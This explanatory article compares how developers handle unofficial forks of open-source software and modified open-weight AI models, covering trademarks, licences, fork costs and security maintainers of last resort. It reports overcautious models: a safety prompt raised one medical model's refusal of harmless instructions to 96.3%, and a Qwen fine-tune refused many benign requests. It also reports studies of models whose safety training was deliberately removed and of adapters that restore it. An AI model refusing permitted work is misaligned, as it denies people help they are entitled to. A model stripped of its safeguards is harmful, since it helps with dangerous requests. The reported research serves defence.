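# How developers respond to unofficial modified versions of open-source software and open-weight AI models

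## What a developer still controls after releasing code or weights

Developers of open-source software publish its source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Some AI companies similarly let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. In both cases, other people can then make versions that the original developer never approved. Many of these versions fix a bug or add a language that the developer had no time for. Others use the project's name for something its developers would not endorse, or remove protections they built in.

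The developer can respond by adopting the change, withholding the project's name, enforcing the licence, withdrawing the release, cutting the modified version off from services, or preparing for modification before release. How much each of these achieves depends on what the developer still controls after release, and developers have little control over copies that other people have already downloaded.

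Programmers use "upstream" for the person, project or company that made the original, and "downstream" for anyone who changes a release and uses or redistributes the result.

### Patches, forks and derivatives

The smallest change to a program is a patch, a file that lists which lines to delete and which to insert. A downstream modifier can offer the patch to the upstream developer, now usually as a pull request (a proposal to merge the change, made through a hosting site such as GitHub), or can publish a changed copy instead. A separately maintained copy of a code base is called a fork.

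*Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020) describes how "fork" once meant a competing product, often created after developers quarreled, and now mostly means an ordinary working copy whose changes go back to the original. The older sense survives in the term "hard fork", a copy that stops taking the original's updates, while a "soft fork" keeps taking them. Hard forks remain relatively rare, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), even though GitHub has made them easier to start.

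HedgeDoc, a program for writing notes together, has been through several forks. According to Open Source Security, a podcast and blog, it began as HackMD and became CodiMD before taking its present name. HackMD was first released under the MIT licence, which places few conditions on reuse and allowed a proprietary version to grow out of the shared project. The community edition then moved to the AGPL, which requires people who distribute a changed version, or run one as an online service, to share their source code. A hard fork of this kind also needs new names, logos and web addresses throughout. The projects still have code in common, including its flaws, so each has to keep watching the other's security fixes, possibly for years.

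Upstream developers cannot always list all the forks of their work. GitHub records a fork only when somebody creates it on the site, and Pietri and colleagues point out that several complete copies of the Linux kernel's history on GitHub are not labeled as forks. They instead look for shared commits. A commit is a recorded step in a project's history, with an identifier computed from its contents, so two repositories that contain the same commit share some history, wherever they are stored.

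In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most public models, because the developers release the weights but not the training code and data. Some licences also add restrictions, as Meta's does for its Llama models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves or improve it at some task. Merging combines the weights of several models. A model made either way is called a derivative.

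A repackaged copy is the same model, compressed or converted so that it runs on ordinary computers. The usual compression method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. A model with eight billion weights takes about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, half that at 16 bits, and around 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Repackaged copies of an altered model keep the alteration, and they are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for every model whose safeguards somebody had removed.

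### Adaptation, accident and deliberate removal

Much modification is what the upstream developer hoped for. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations could do it. With public weights, other organisations can fine-tune an existing model instead. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting one for a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking.

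Other people who modify a model weaken its safeguards unintentionally. Developers normally give a model safety training so that it refuses harmful requests, and later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can weaken the effect of that training. Organisations may then adopt a public fine-tune without repeating the safety training, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk.

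Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, which the researchers treat as its medically trained counterpart, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. Another medical fine-tune of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so the effect evidently depends heavily on how the medical training is done. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test built on multi-turn conversations, medical models trained from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 4.50 and 4.85 for safety, down from 5.60 and 6.40 for the original models.

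People who hold public weights can also remove the safety training on purpose, though the effort this takes (a model's tamper resistance) varies. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main host for open-weight models, for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had loosened a model's restrictions. After filtering, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts remained as of 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models, chosen by a ranking that favoured large and recent models within each family, and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified models with 80.0%. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

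A gap that wide would remain even with a fair amount of measurement error, but both the count and the averages should be read with caution. The 8,608 repositories came from a keyword search whose terms included "roleplay", so they probably include some models that people altered for fiction. The search also missed safety-removed models with other labels. Many of the repositories hold repackaged copies, so there are fewer than 8,608 distinct models.

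The comparison between 19.2% and 80.0% is not a before-and-after measurement either, because most of the 20 modified models did not have their own original among the five unmodified baselines. One baseline, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Partial compliance counted as compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, though its verdicts (complied or not) matched the author's on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

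The "unsafe" category is also broad. Some of the 50 requests come from Chinese or European regulation, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model that complies with a request may still give a useless answer. Hugging Face counts a new download each time somebody sets up a model on a new machine, so the 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj tracked don't represent 43.1 million people.

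### Inspecting a change, and reaching the copy

A maintainer who receives a patch can read every line that changed, though reviewers still miss things. Comparing two sets of weights also produces a list of differences, but the list may contain billions of small adjustments, and nobody can tell from it what the model will now do. To find out what a fine-tune did, people have to send the model requests and look at its answers.

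Whether a modified model is judged safer or less safe than the original depends on the requests used to test it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not significant. The UltraMedical models were among the safer ones, whereas Li and colleagues found the UltraMedical model they tested to be less safe than its counterpart.

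Both results may well be right. Every Llama model in the robot test broke medical ethics in more than 60% of its responses, so the originals had little caution for fine-tuning to remove. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much more cautious on written medical questions. An upstream developer deciding whether to adopt a fine-tune or complain about one should therefore not rely on a single test.

The test should also include harmless requests. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder about responsible behaviour to the prompts of one small medical model, its refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. Its rate of harmful responses fell at the same time, so a test with only harmful instructions would have shown an improvement.

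Released code also tends to depend on its developer more than released weights do. Many programs need regular security fixes or a server that holds accounts and data, and a modified copy that loses these gets steadily worse or stops working. A downloaded model can answer questions offline, which appeals to many users because they can keep sensitive data on their own devices.

Variants with their safeguards removed seem to run mostly on private machines. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models over the internet. Models of the most common size in the Hugging Face collection, about eight billion weights, fit on a mid-range graphics card.

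The difference between software and open-weight models here is one of degree. Many programs run offline for years without an update, and the largest open-weight models still need rented servers, whose operators can refuse a customer. But an upstream developer who hopes to influence a modified model through updates or server access should assume that the copy needs neither.

### What stays in the developer's hands

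| Still under the developer's control | What the developer can do with it | Does it reach a copy already on someone's disk? |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Object when others put the project's name or logo on a modified version | No. The copy works the same under any name |
| The licence | Demand that users and redistributors keep to its terms; choose new terms for later releases | In law, yes, if the holder breaks the terms. Nothing in the file enforces them |
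| The original download | Take down the official page or repository | No. Existing copies stay where they are |
| Live services | Refuse updates, accounts or server access to modified versions | Only if the copy needs the service. A downloaded model usually does not |
| Future versions | Change the next release, or decide not to publish one | Only if the holder chooses to install it |

The name and the original download both affect how newcomers find the software and what they think it is. Control over them is more useful when the developer holds it directly, and a developer whose only official page is an account on someone else's site has less to withhold. Drawing on HedgeDoc's history, Open Source Security advises projects to use web addresses they own, so that moving to another host doesn't leave every link pointing to the old one.

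The licence is the only control that follows a copy wherever it goes, but it binds people, so the developer has to learn who holds or distributes the copy and show that it descends from the original. Shared commits can establish descent for code, but the evidence is often weaker for models. Sokhansanj had to infer each model's family from names, tags and configuration files, and notes that modifiers can conceal it. The accounts behind the modified models appear to belong mostly to individuals and small teams, who do not have to identify themselves. Changing the licence does little about existing copies, because new terms normally apply only to new releases. When Redis, a widely used database, changed its licence, other developers started a fork called Valkey.

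A company that runs a closed model only on its own servers can fix a fault for every user at once. Open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, as Bengio and colleagues note, and nobody can recall weights after release. Software users often have a reason to update, because known security holes accumulate in old versions. Someone who chose a safety-removed variant because it does not refuse requests has no such reason to install an official version that does. If the new version is much more capable, they may download it anyway and remove its safety training too.

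## Merging the changes or issuing an official version

A developer who likes someone else's changes to a release can make them official. For code, this usually means merging them. Weights are much harder to merge, so a model developer normally has to train and publish another version instead.

### From one patch to a new main line

To absorb a fork, a maintainer first reads its changes, runs the project's tests on them and asks for corrections. After merging a patch into the official code base, the project's maintainers have to keep it working. When a fork contains a lot of good code, reviewing it patch by patch can take months, and the people who wrote it are often best able to judge it. The project may then let them approve changes and help decide what goes into a release. It can also adopt the fork as its main line and publish the fork's code as the next official release under the original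 name.

Sharing governance needs more care than merging changes, because a new maintainer can approve changes that nobody else has read. In early 2024 a programmer tried to put a backdoor into xz, a data compression library for Linux, according to IT Brew's *An ‘EmeritOSS’ effort maintains archived open-source projects* (2026). *The Maintainer of Last Resort*, a proposal from the open-source security company Chainguard, attributes the episode partly to a burned-out maintainer who worked alone and had no good way to hand the project on.

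Maintainers also have less time for review than they used to, because AI tools now find security flaws faster than people can fix them. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, says its security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers using the same tools were reporting the same flaws. Many of these reports are now correct, so maintainers cannot discard them. A useful patch has to compete with these reports for maintainers' attention, and its author may find it quicker to publish a fork.

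### What a separate copy costs

Publishing a fork is cheap, but keeping it up to date is not. Each time the original changes, the fork's developers have to move their own changes onto the new version, which programmers call rebasing. Desaulniers (2023), in *Forking is not free*, offers a rough formula for the cost:

Cost = R × (E + D × U × C)

R is the number of planned rebases, E the expertise lost over time, D the number of changes in the fork, U the number of changes in the original, and C a factor for how often the two sets of changes conflict. Lost expertise matters because the people who wrote the fork's changes may have left by the time a test fails, leaving nobody who knows what the changes were for.

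The formula implies that putting off a rebase saves less than it seems to. Suppose the original gains 100 changes every quarter. A fork that rebases quarterly has to merge 100 changes four times a year, and a fork that rebases annually has to merge 400 once. R × U is 400 in both cases, so the only saving is on E, which itself grows with the delay. Meanwhile, the annual fork can go months without the original's security fixes unless its developers copy them across one at a time.

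The formula is only a sketch: Desaulniers suspects that part of it should grow exponentially, and he leaves out the effort of testing, which can be considerable even when no changes conflict. He has seen rebases take years. He advises getting changes accepted upstream, which reduces D. The upstream maintainer then has to maintain those changes, and so can reasonably turn down a good patch that only a few people need.

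### When nobody is there to merge

A patch helps few people if nobody is left to accept it. Sonatype, a software security company, estimates that 5% to 15% of the components in companies' software are abandoned and will receive no more fixes, according to IT Brew. In December 2025 Chainguard started EmeritOSS, a programme that maintains mature projects whose developers have moved on. It had taken in 13 projects by January. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told IT Brew that he did not know how far the team could expand the programme or whether it would pay for itself.

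On 25 June the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced a much larger effort called Akrites, a joint security team for critical open-source software. Its founding members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. Each member contributes one to ten engineers and pays a fee, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026).

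Akrites takes in reports of security flaws, removes duplicates, checks that the flaws are real, prepares fixes, and coordinates when to make each flaw public. This should spare maintainers much of the work of sorting reports. Francis Perron, who directs its response team, wrote on the oss-security mailing list that Akrites would by default involve maintainers early and have a patch ready before any disclosure, with exceptions for projects that work differently (Perron, 2026). By mid-August Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer estimated that 30% were duplicates. He expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September.

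The Linux Foundation says that Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish the fix itself when a critical package has no active maintainer. Chainguard, one of the founding members, proposes a service of the same name that would also step in when the maintainer responds but cannot fix the flaw in time. Chainguard has not decided how long to wait, but suggests that this might depend on the severity of the flaw and on how the project has responded before.

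The service would create one recognised fork, merge the fix and publish finished builds through package registries (sites from which programmers' tools download components). Most organisations install built packages and rarely compile their dependencies from source, so a patch in a blog post does little for them. Chainguard expects that, without a shared service, several companies would publish competing fixes for the same library, and users would have to guess which to trust. To keep the work manageable, the service would fix only the latest version of each package and publish an end date for each fork. If the original maintainer returned, the project would go back to them after a review period.

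Chainguard estimates that five engineers could handle 1,000 to 2,000 fixes a year, at a cost of two to four million dollars, if most reports arrive with a usable patch. If the engineers have to write most of the fixes themselves, they might manage a few hundred. The company admits that both figures are guesses and plans to test them by running the service. For comparison, it says that Glasswing, a restricted Anthropic programme that uses the Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws, found nearly 3,900 serious ones in about a thousand open-source projects in one quarter, while only dozens of patches had been published.

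According to the proposal, the main danger is that an attacker could take over the service, which would expose everyone who trusted its builds at once. Chainguard considers that outcome worse than never having built the service. If the service only falls behind, users are no worse off than they are today.

### The dispute over fixing other people's projects

Some open-source developers see these plans as a threat. Eli Schwartz, a developer who posts from a Gentoo Linux address, wrote on the oss-security list that the Linux Foundation would fork projects that did not fix their software "fast enough" and declare itself the new maintainer. He added that the foundation was offering this instead of the financial support that maintainers had lacked for 20 years. Perez (2026) quoted the message and asked where Akrites had stated any such policy.

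Wheeler (2026) replied by pointing to the announcement, which limits the last resort to packages with no active maintainer. That is a fair correction about Akrites. But Schwartz's description fits Chainguard's broader proposal fairly well, and Chainguard helped to found Akrites, so his worry about where the idea might lead is understandable.

His complaint about money is harder to settle. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in security grants from seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but a maintainer of a small library may still receive none of it.

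The word "active" also leaves room for disagreement. Sebastian Pipping asked on the list how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity, would make a maintainer inactive, and called for an official answer. The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) pointed him to a document on abandoned dependencies that he thought might explain the method. The founders' open letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, uses narrower wording than the announcement, referring to packages with "no one maintaining" them. A volunteer who looks at a project twice a year would count as maintaining it under the letter's wording but might not count as active under the announcement's.

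Shepherd (2026) objected that a project's licence and copyright remain in force when its maintainer becomes inactive, and that a licence that allows forks may still forbid them to use the project's name. Rainbolt (2026) considered this a minor point, since Akrites could rename the fork, as the Linux Foundation did with Valkey. He gave the example of cJSON, which he described as an unmaintained library in which AI tools had found many flaws, and argued that its users care most about somebody fixing it.

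For an abandoned project, Rainbolt seems to be right. Nobody loses control of anything they were using, and users get a fix they would not otherwise have had. But programmers' tools fetch packages by name, so a renamed fork protects only the users who notice it and switch. The objection is stronger when a maintainer is present but slow. A well-funded body would be telling users to leave a project whose developer is still working on it, and the developer may find it hard to win them back. Publishing the criteria for inactivity and a way to appeal in advance would address much of this dispute.

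### Why a fine-tune rarely comes back as a patch

Open-weight developers face a different problem. Many people improve their models, but seldom in a form that anyone can review. A list of changed weights does not show how the model will behave, and modifiers often publish the weights without the training data or the recipe. The description on the download page is not reliable either.

*Safety Direction Adapter*, a paper from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, compares public derivatives of two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with the originals. It scores each model from 0 to 100 on four measures: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows how many points six of the derivatives gained or lost relative to the original.

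| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's own version before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama fine-tune with its refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama fine-tune for writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent (Llama) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
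| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

A developer who judged these versions by their labels would have been wrong about several of them. The version whose maker tried to remove its refusals was only slightly less safe than the original on these tests, a far smaller difference than Sokhansanj found between modified and unmodified models. The model's small size or the choice of tests may explain why the difference was smaller. Vikhr-Instruct was safer than Meta's original on both safety measures, so third-party changes do not always make a model less cautious. The Qwen fine-tune was also much safer, but it refused so many harmless requests that few people would want it as an official version.

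Even a good fine-tune goes out of date when the developer releases a new model. Programmers can often adapt a patch to the next version of a program, but weight changes made for one model generally do not fit a model with a different structure, and they may not have the same effect even when the structure matches. Modifiers usually have to train again from the new weights.

An upstream developer who wants to adopt an improvement from a modified model would do better to ask for the training data and recipe than for the finished weights. The developer can then read the data, or at least a sample of it, repeat the training on the current model and run the full set of safety tests. This takes much longer than merging a patch, but it gives the developer a model they understand well enough to maintain.

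### Kinds of official version

Developers can also anticipate what modifiers want and supply it themselves. Many publish a base model alongside the finished one. A base model is trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so people who plan to do their own training can start from it without first undoing the developer's.

In the table, Meta's base model scored 34.5 points lower than the instruction-trained version at refusing to help with cyberattacks, and 13.5 points lower on general ability. The base model suits researchers and companies that will train it further, but it will probably disappoint someone who just wants a chat model that answers more questions.

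A specialised official version is a model that the developer has trained for a particular field, such as medicine, and tested before release. The argument for releasing one is that specialised training produces widely varying results, as Li and colleagues found with two medical fine-tunes of the same Llama model. A hospital cannot easily tell such models apart, and the upstream developer is better placed to compare them because it knows how the original behaves. Developers cannot cover every field, though, and third parties will keep making versions for small languages and narrow professions.

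The third option is a less restricted version for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Security researchers, for instance, need help with requests that look like preparation for an attack. Poireault describes two such programmes from spring 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only through Glasswing, and OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber. Both companies keep their models on servers they control and can cut off a customer who misuses them. A developer who sent the weights to vetted users would lose that power, because a single leaked copy would let anyone use the model. For open-weight developers, vetted access probably works best as a hosted service alongside the public release.

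### A patch to restore lost safety

An upstream developer could also publish a correction for other people's fine-tunes. Safety Direction Adapter proposes a way to do this without retraining. The researchers record the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference between the two sets is a "safety direction", a pattern associated with treating a request as harmful. They turn this into an adapter, a small file of weight changes that strengthens the pattern. Anyone who runs a fine-tune of the same original can load the adapter and remove it later.

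The main advantage is that one adapter works for a whole family of derivatives. The researchers tried six ways of computing the direction. For small models, the simpler ones took one or two minutes on a single, fairly old graphics processor. Those that first require the model to write answers and other models to grade them need more preparation.

The researchers tested the adapters on the two small model families with 15 public benchmarks. They measured success as the share of the points lost in fine-tuning that the adapter restored. The Llama derivatives had lost an average of 4.2 points across the four measures, and the adapter restored about 2.3, or 55%. On refusing harmful requests alone, they had lost about 4.9 points and the adapter added about 8.5, so the patched models were on average more cautious than Meta's original. Their scores for harmless requests and general ability hardly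 changed.

The eight "fine-tunes" in the Llama average include Meta's untuned base model, which has lost nothing through fine-tuning. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.2 points to about 2.6. The 55% therefore partly measures how well the adapter adds caution to a model that never had much, which is not quite the problem the adapter is meant to solve.

The results for Qwen are weaker. Its derivatives had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, losing a mean of 20.1 points on that measure, though they were no less safe on average. The adapter recovered about 36% of the overall loss and made the models safer than the original, but some versions of it improved safety while worsening responses to harmless requests or general ability. A developer would have to check each model family separately, and ideally each fine-tune.

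The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the questions used to compute the direction, although no question appeared in both groups. When the researchers took the harmless examples from a different dataset, the effect on general ability or harmless requests switched from a gain to a loss, or the reverse, on some of the harder models. The adapter looks promising for ordinary use, but its value against determined users is unknown because the researchers did not test the patched models against people who adapt their wording to get around a refusal.

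Whoever runs the model decides whether to load the adapter. The researchers have in mind a company that finds a useful fine-tune on a public site and wants to make it safer before offering it to customers. Those customers can reach the model only through the company's service, so they cannot switch the adapter off. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and people who chose the model because it does not refuse have a reason to. The researchers do not claim to protect against attackers who have access to the weights. They also warn that publishing such adapters carries risks, because the same knowledge can help people weaken refusals.

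Adapters of this kind could still help. Many fine-tuned models lose safety by accident, and the organisations that adopt them would presumably want it restored. An upstream developer already has the original model and its test results, so once it had weighed that risk, it could publish an adapter with each release with little extra work.

### Whether an official version reduces demand

The usual argument for an official version is that fewer people will then look for unofficial ones. This is plausible for software, because most users of a fork want a feature or a fix, and once the original has it they can stop rebasing. Chainguard uses similar reasoning to propose a single recognised fork in place of several competing ones, though there is no evidence yet from its service that users would switch.

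The argument for issuing an official version is less convincing for models with their safeguards removed. Meta published an official version of Llama-3.2-1B without instruction training, and somebody still removed the refusals from the instruction-trained version. The reason may be that the modified version lost 1.9 points of general ability compared with Meta's instruction-trained model, while the official base model was 13.5 points behind. This is only one small model, and the comparison doesn't measure how many more people would have made such versions if Meta had published no base model. Still, an official version that is clearly worse at ordinary tasks is unlikely to draw many people away from unofficial ones.

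Vetted access has a similar limit. It should appeal to security professionals who need the best available model and have an employer to vouch for them. But people who run a model at home for privacy and people planning crimes will not want to hand over identity documents.

Critics of issuing an official version can argue that it lends approval to the change. A company's lawyers may forbid staff to use an anonymous variant with its safety training removed but allow one from the original developer, so an official release could spread the change to people who would never have looked for it. How much this matters depends on what users want. If they are turning to modified models because the original refuses harmless medical or legal questions, the developer can reduce those refusals in the main release and defend the decision openly. But if they want help with poisoning or malware, no official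 version could satisfy them without causing the harm that the safety training was meant to prevent.

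## Keeping the project's name off modified versions

A developer who does not want to adopt someone's changes can still insist that the changed version use another name. Open-source licences allow this because they usually give permission to copy the code but not to use the project's name or logo.

### Copyright and trademark

An open-source licence gives permission under copyright, which covers the code. A trademark is a separate right in a name or logo that identifies who makes a product. Many licences don't mention trademarks, and others explicitly grant no rights in them.

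In 2016 Christopher Sean Morrison asked on an open-source licensing list how a government agency could stop someone from distributing a version of its software designed to embarrass the agency. Ingo (2016), in *open source licenses addressing malicious derivatives*, replied that developers commonly use trademarks for this and seldom use the licence. A trademark claim doesn't restrict the code, so it is compatible even with licences that forbid redistributors to add restrictions. He cited Red Hat as an example, which lets others copy its commercial Linux system but requires them to remove its trademarks. CentOS, a free copy of that system, might therefore refer to Red Hat in its documentation only as an "upstream vendor".

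To win a trademark claim, a developer generally has to show that people are likely to think the modified version comes from the project or has its approval. People who release a fork under its own name can normally say which project it came from. In *Trust Isn't Automatic in Open Source*, a post for the Linux Foundation, BekahHW (2025) describes a typical problem in which a company sells its own product under a project's name, and some users assume the project is behind it, while others are frustrated when it breaks. The foundation's lawyers look after more than 1,800 trademark registrations for its projects, but most small projects have no lawyers.

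### OBS Studio and Fedora

OBS Studio is a free program for recording and streaming video. Its developers publish an official Linux version on Flathub, a site for applications in the Flatpak format. Fedora, a Linux operating system, builds its own Flatpaks of many of the same programs, and its software centre gave these priority over Flathub's. People who installed OBS Studio on Fedora could therefore get Fedora's build without realising it.

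In January 2025, Fedora's Flatpak of OBS Studio was faulty, and Joel Bethke of the OBS project opened an issue with Fedora's packagers titled *Broken OBS Studio Flatpak presented as official package*. He wrote that users were complaining to OBS because they thought they had the official version. He asked Fedora either to remove its package or to make clear that it came from a third party. He also asked why anyone had taken a working Flatpak, broken it and ranked it above the original.

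Someone then proposed that Fedora's desktop team put Flathub first, and people from the two projects argued in the comments. GamingOnLinux reported that on 12 February Bethke accused Fedora of name-calling and declared its build a "hostile fork". He demanded that Fedora remove OBS's name, logo and other branding, gave it until 21 February to respond, and warned of legal action. Fedora marked the package as "end of life".

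Bethke withdrew the demand before the deadline, after speaking with Fedora's project leader, Matthew Miller, and the developer Yaakov Selkowitz, according to heise's *After threats of legal action*. The two sides agreed that Fedora would fix the faults in recording and streaming by updating its build with version 6.8.2 of Qt, a library that OBS Studio uses for its interface. In the longer term, Fedora would make it easier for users to see where to report bugs in packages it had customised. Bethke acknowledged that this was difficult for such a large project and offered to help.

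The packagers had a case too. One GamingOnLinux reader quoted a reply in which a Fedora contributor said that a complaint to one group of volunteers does not reach the whole project, and that OBS had been quick to make extreme threats. The same reader noted that OBS's official Flatpak relied on an outdated runtime (a set of shared libraries) that no longer received security updates. Bethke had written in December that OBS would update once it had checked that the newer packages did not break anything. Fedora's build seems to have used a newer runtime, which provided security updates but did not run OBS Studio properly.

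Another reader objected to OBS's use of the trademark. This reader argued that if a project lets packagers use its name and later withdraws permission from one, the others cannot know whether they will be next, so the project should announce a fixed rule in advance. Someone else answered that only rich organisations can afford to police every use of a name, so it was reasonable for OBS to pursue only the cases that caused real trouble.

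The settlement partly supports the objection. Fedora agreed to fix the program and improve its bug reporting, and its package kept the OBS name. The trademark gave OBS a say in how Fedora built the software, which an open-source licence would not normally provide. But OBS had first offered to accept a clear label, which Fedora could have added in January. That would have dealt with most of the confusion without a new name or a legal threat.

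### Firefox as Iceweasel

Debian, another Linux system, had a much longer dispute of this kind with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *The end of the Iceweasel Age* (Willis, 2016) traces it to 2004. At the time, Mozilla allowed its logo only on versions that left the search engines, extensions and directory structure unchanged, and redistributors needed its approval for any other modification. Debian had to make some changes, for instance so that its own package manager could update the browser. Mozilla also objected to Debian copying recent security fixes into older versions of Firefox, which Debian did because it supported each of its stable releases for much longer than Mozilla supported a version of the browser.

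Debian could not use the Firefox logo because the licence for the image files prohibited modification. One set of Mozilla's rules would have let Debian keep the Firefox name without the logo. But by the time Debian was changing the name, Mozilla considered that a trademark violation, according to Internet News' *Debian Fights Mozilla's Fire, Thunder With 'Ice'*. Special permission for Debian would not have solved the problem, because Debian's guidelines require that everyone who receives its software get the same rights. Ray (2006), in *Not Any Browser*, complained that Mozilla seemed to want "veto rights" over how Debian maintained and released its packages.

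Debian renamed the Firefox browser to Iceweasel and the Thunderbird email program to Icedove, which let it patch both without asking Mozilla. Iceweasel was Firefox rebuilt with minimal changes, so it was hardly a fork, as Willis points out.

Debian returned to the Firefox name after Mozilla relaxed its trademark policy. By 2016 Mozilla withheld its trademarks only from versions with "significant functional changes", and it offered releases with longer support that Debian could follow. That February, Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru proposed that Debian call the browser Firefox again, and wrote that Debian's patches did not affect the browser's quality. Debian planned to make the change in its next major version, due in early 2017.

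Paul Wise, who took part in Debian's discussion, still found it unclear how much a packager could change before needing Mozilla's consent. Connor (2016) replied for Mozilla in *Bug#815006* that Debian was not getting an exception, and that Mozilla had always tried to allow changes that did not harm users' security or privacy or make Firefox behave in ways they would not expect. This standard is easier for packagers than getting every patch approved, but they still have to guess how Mozilla will judge a particular change. Mozilla had kept its name off Debian's browser for about ten years over changes it later found harmless.

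### The Mac version of Notepad++

Don Ho created Notepad++, a code editor for Windows, in 2003. In April 2026 Andrey Letov, a developer in New York, released a Mac version he had built with the help of AI tools. The code was open source, so he was free to do this, but he also used the Notepad++ name and logo. According to DebugPoint News, his website closely resembled the official one, listed the download as "Notepad++ 1.0.5" and credited Ho as the author.

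Ho had never released a Mac version. On 1 May he published a blog post calling the port a fake, and he also filed a trademark complaint with Cloudflare, an internet services company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ creator threatens legal action over macOS port of open-source app*. Ho wrote that the port had already fooled people, including technology journalists. Slashdot's *'Notepad++ For Mac' Release Is Disavowed By the Creator of the Original* quotes an Ars Technica writer who had also seen news of the port circulating as though it came from the original project.

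Letov soon promised a new name, logo and web address, and said he was making the changes in consultation with Ho, according to heise's *Trademark violation*. By 13 May the app had become Nextpad++, as MacRumors' *Notepad++ Mac Port Renamed Nextpad++ After Trademark Row* (2026) reported. The dispute lasted less than two weeks, and Mac users could still have the editor. It was simpler than the argument over OBS Studio because Ho objected to the branding but not to the port.

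### Why Llama derivatives have to use the name

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, takes the opposite approach. Anyone who uses Llama 3.1 to create or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama" (the full text is in CrowdStrike's *Legal Notices*). The licence otherwise allows only "reasonable and customary" use of Meta's names to describe and redistribute the model. Any goodwill from the use of "Llama" on other people's models belongs to Meta, so the rule was probably meant at least partly to secure credit for the company.

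The naming rule covers some models that contain none of Meta's weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1 to write training data for a new model, for which "Llama Xxxx" would be an acceptable name. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted this kind of training, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allowed it in return for attribution. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison, shows that the required prefix also changed from "Llama 3" to "Llama".

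A common prefix helps people trace where a model came from. Sokhansanj could have sorted modified models into families more easily if every Llama derivative had followed the rule. If researchers find a flaw in Llama, organisations that use a model with "Llama" in its name also know to check it.

But the prefix is a weak clue. It no longer has to include the version number, and it doesn't distinguish models built from Meta's weights from those only trained on Llama's output, which may not share a flaw in those weights. Modifiers don't always use the prefix, either. CyberXP_Agent, one of the Llama-3.2 derivatives in the comparison of fine-tunes above, lacks it. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also leave it out.

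The rule also puts Meta's brand on models that Meta has not tested. Users can't tell from the names alone that Meta made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, which was far less safe in Li and colleagues' tests. Hugging Face displays the publisher's account name next to the model's, but that only helps people who know which account is Meta's.

Meta requires the Llama name even on models that may behave nothing like the original. The naming clause has no exception for models that Meta would reject, so a variant with its safety measures removed must carry the name too. Meta could object to the variant under other terms of the licence, but it would probably struggle to complain about a name it had required. Mozilla, by contrast, kept the Firefox name off a browser with trivial changes.

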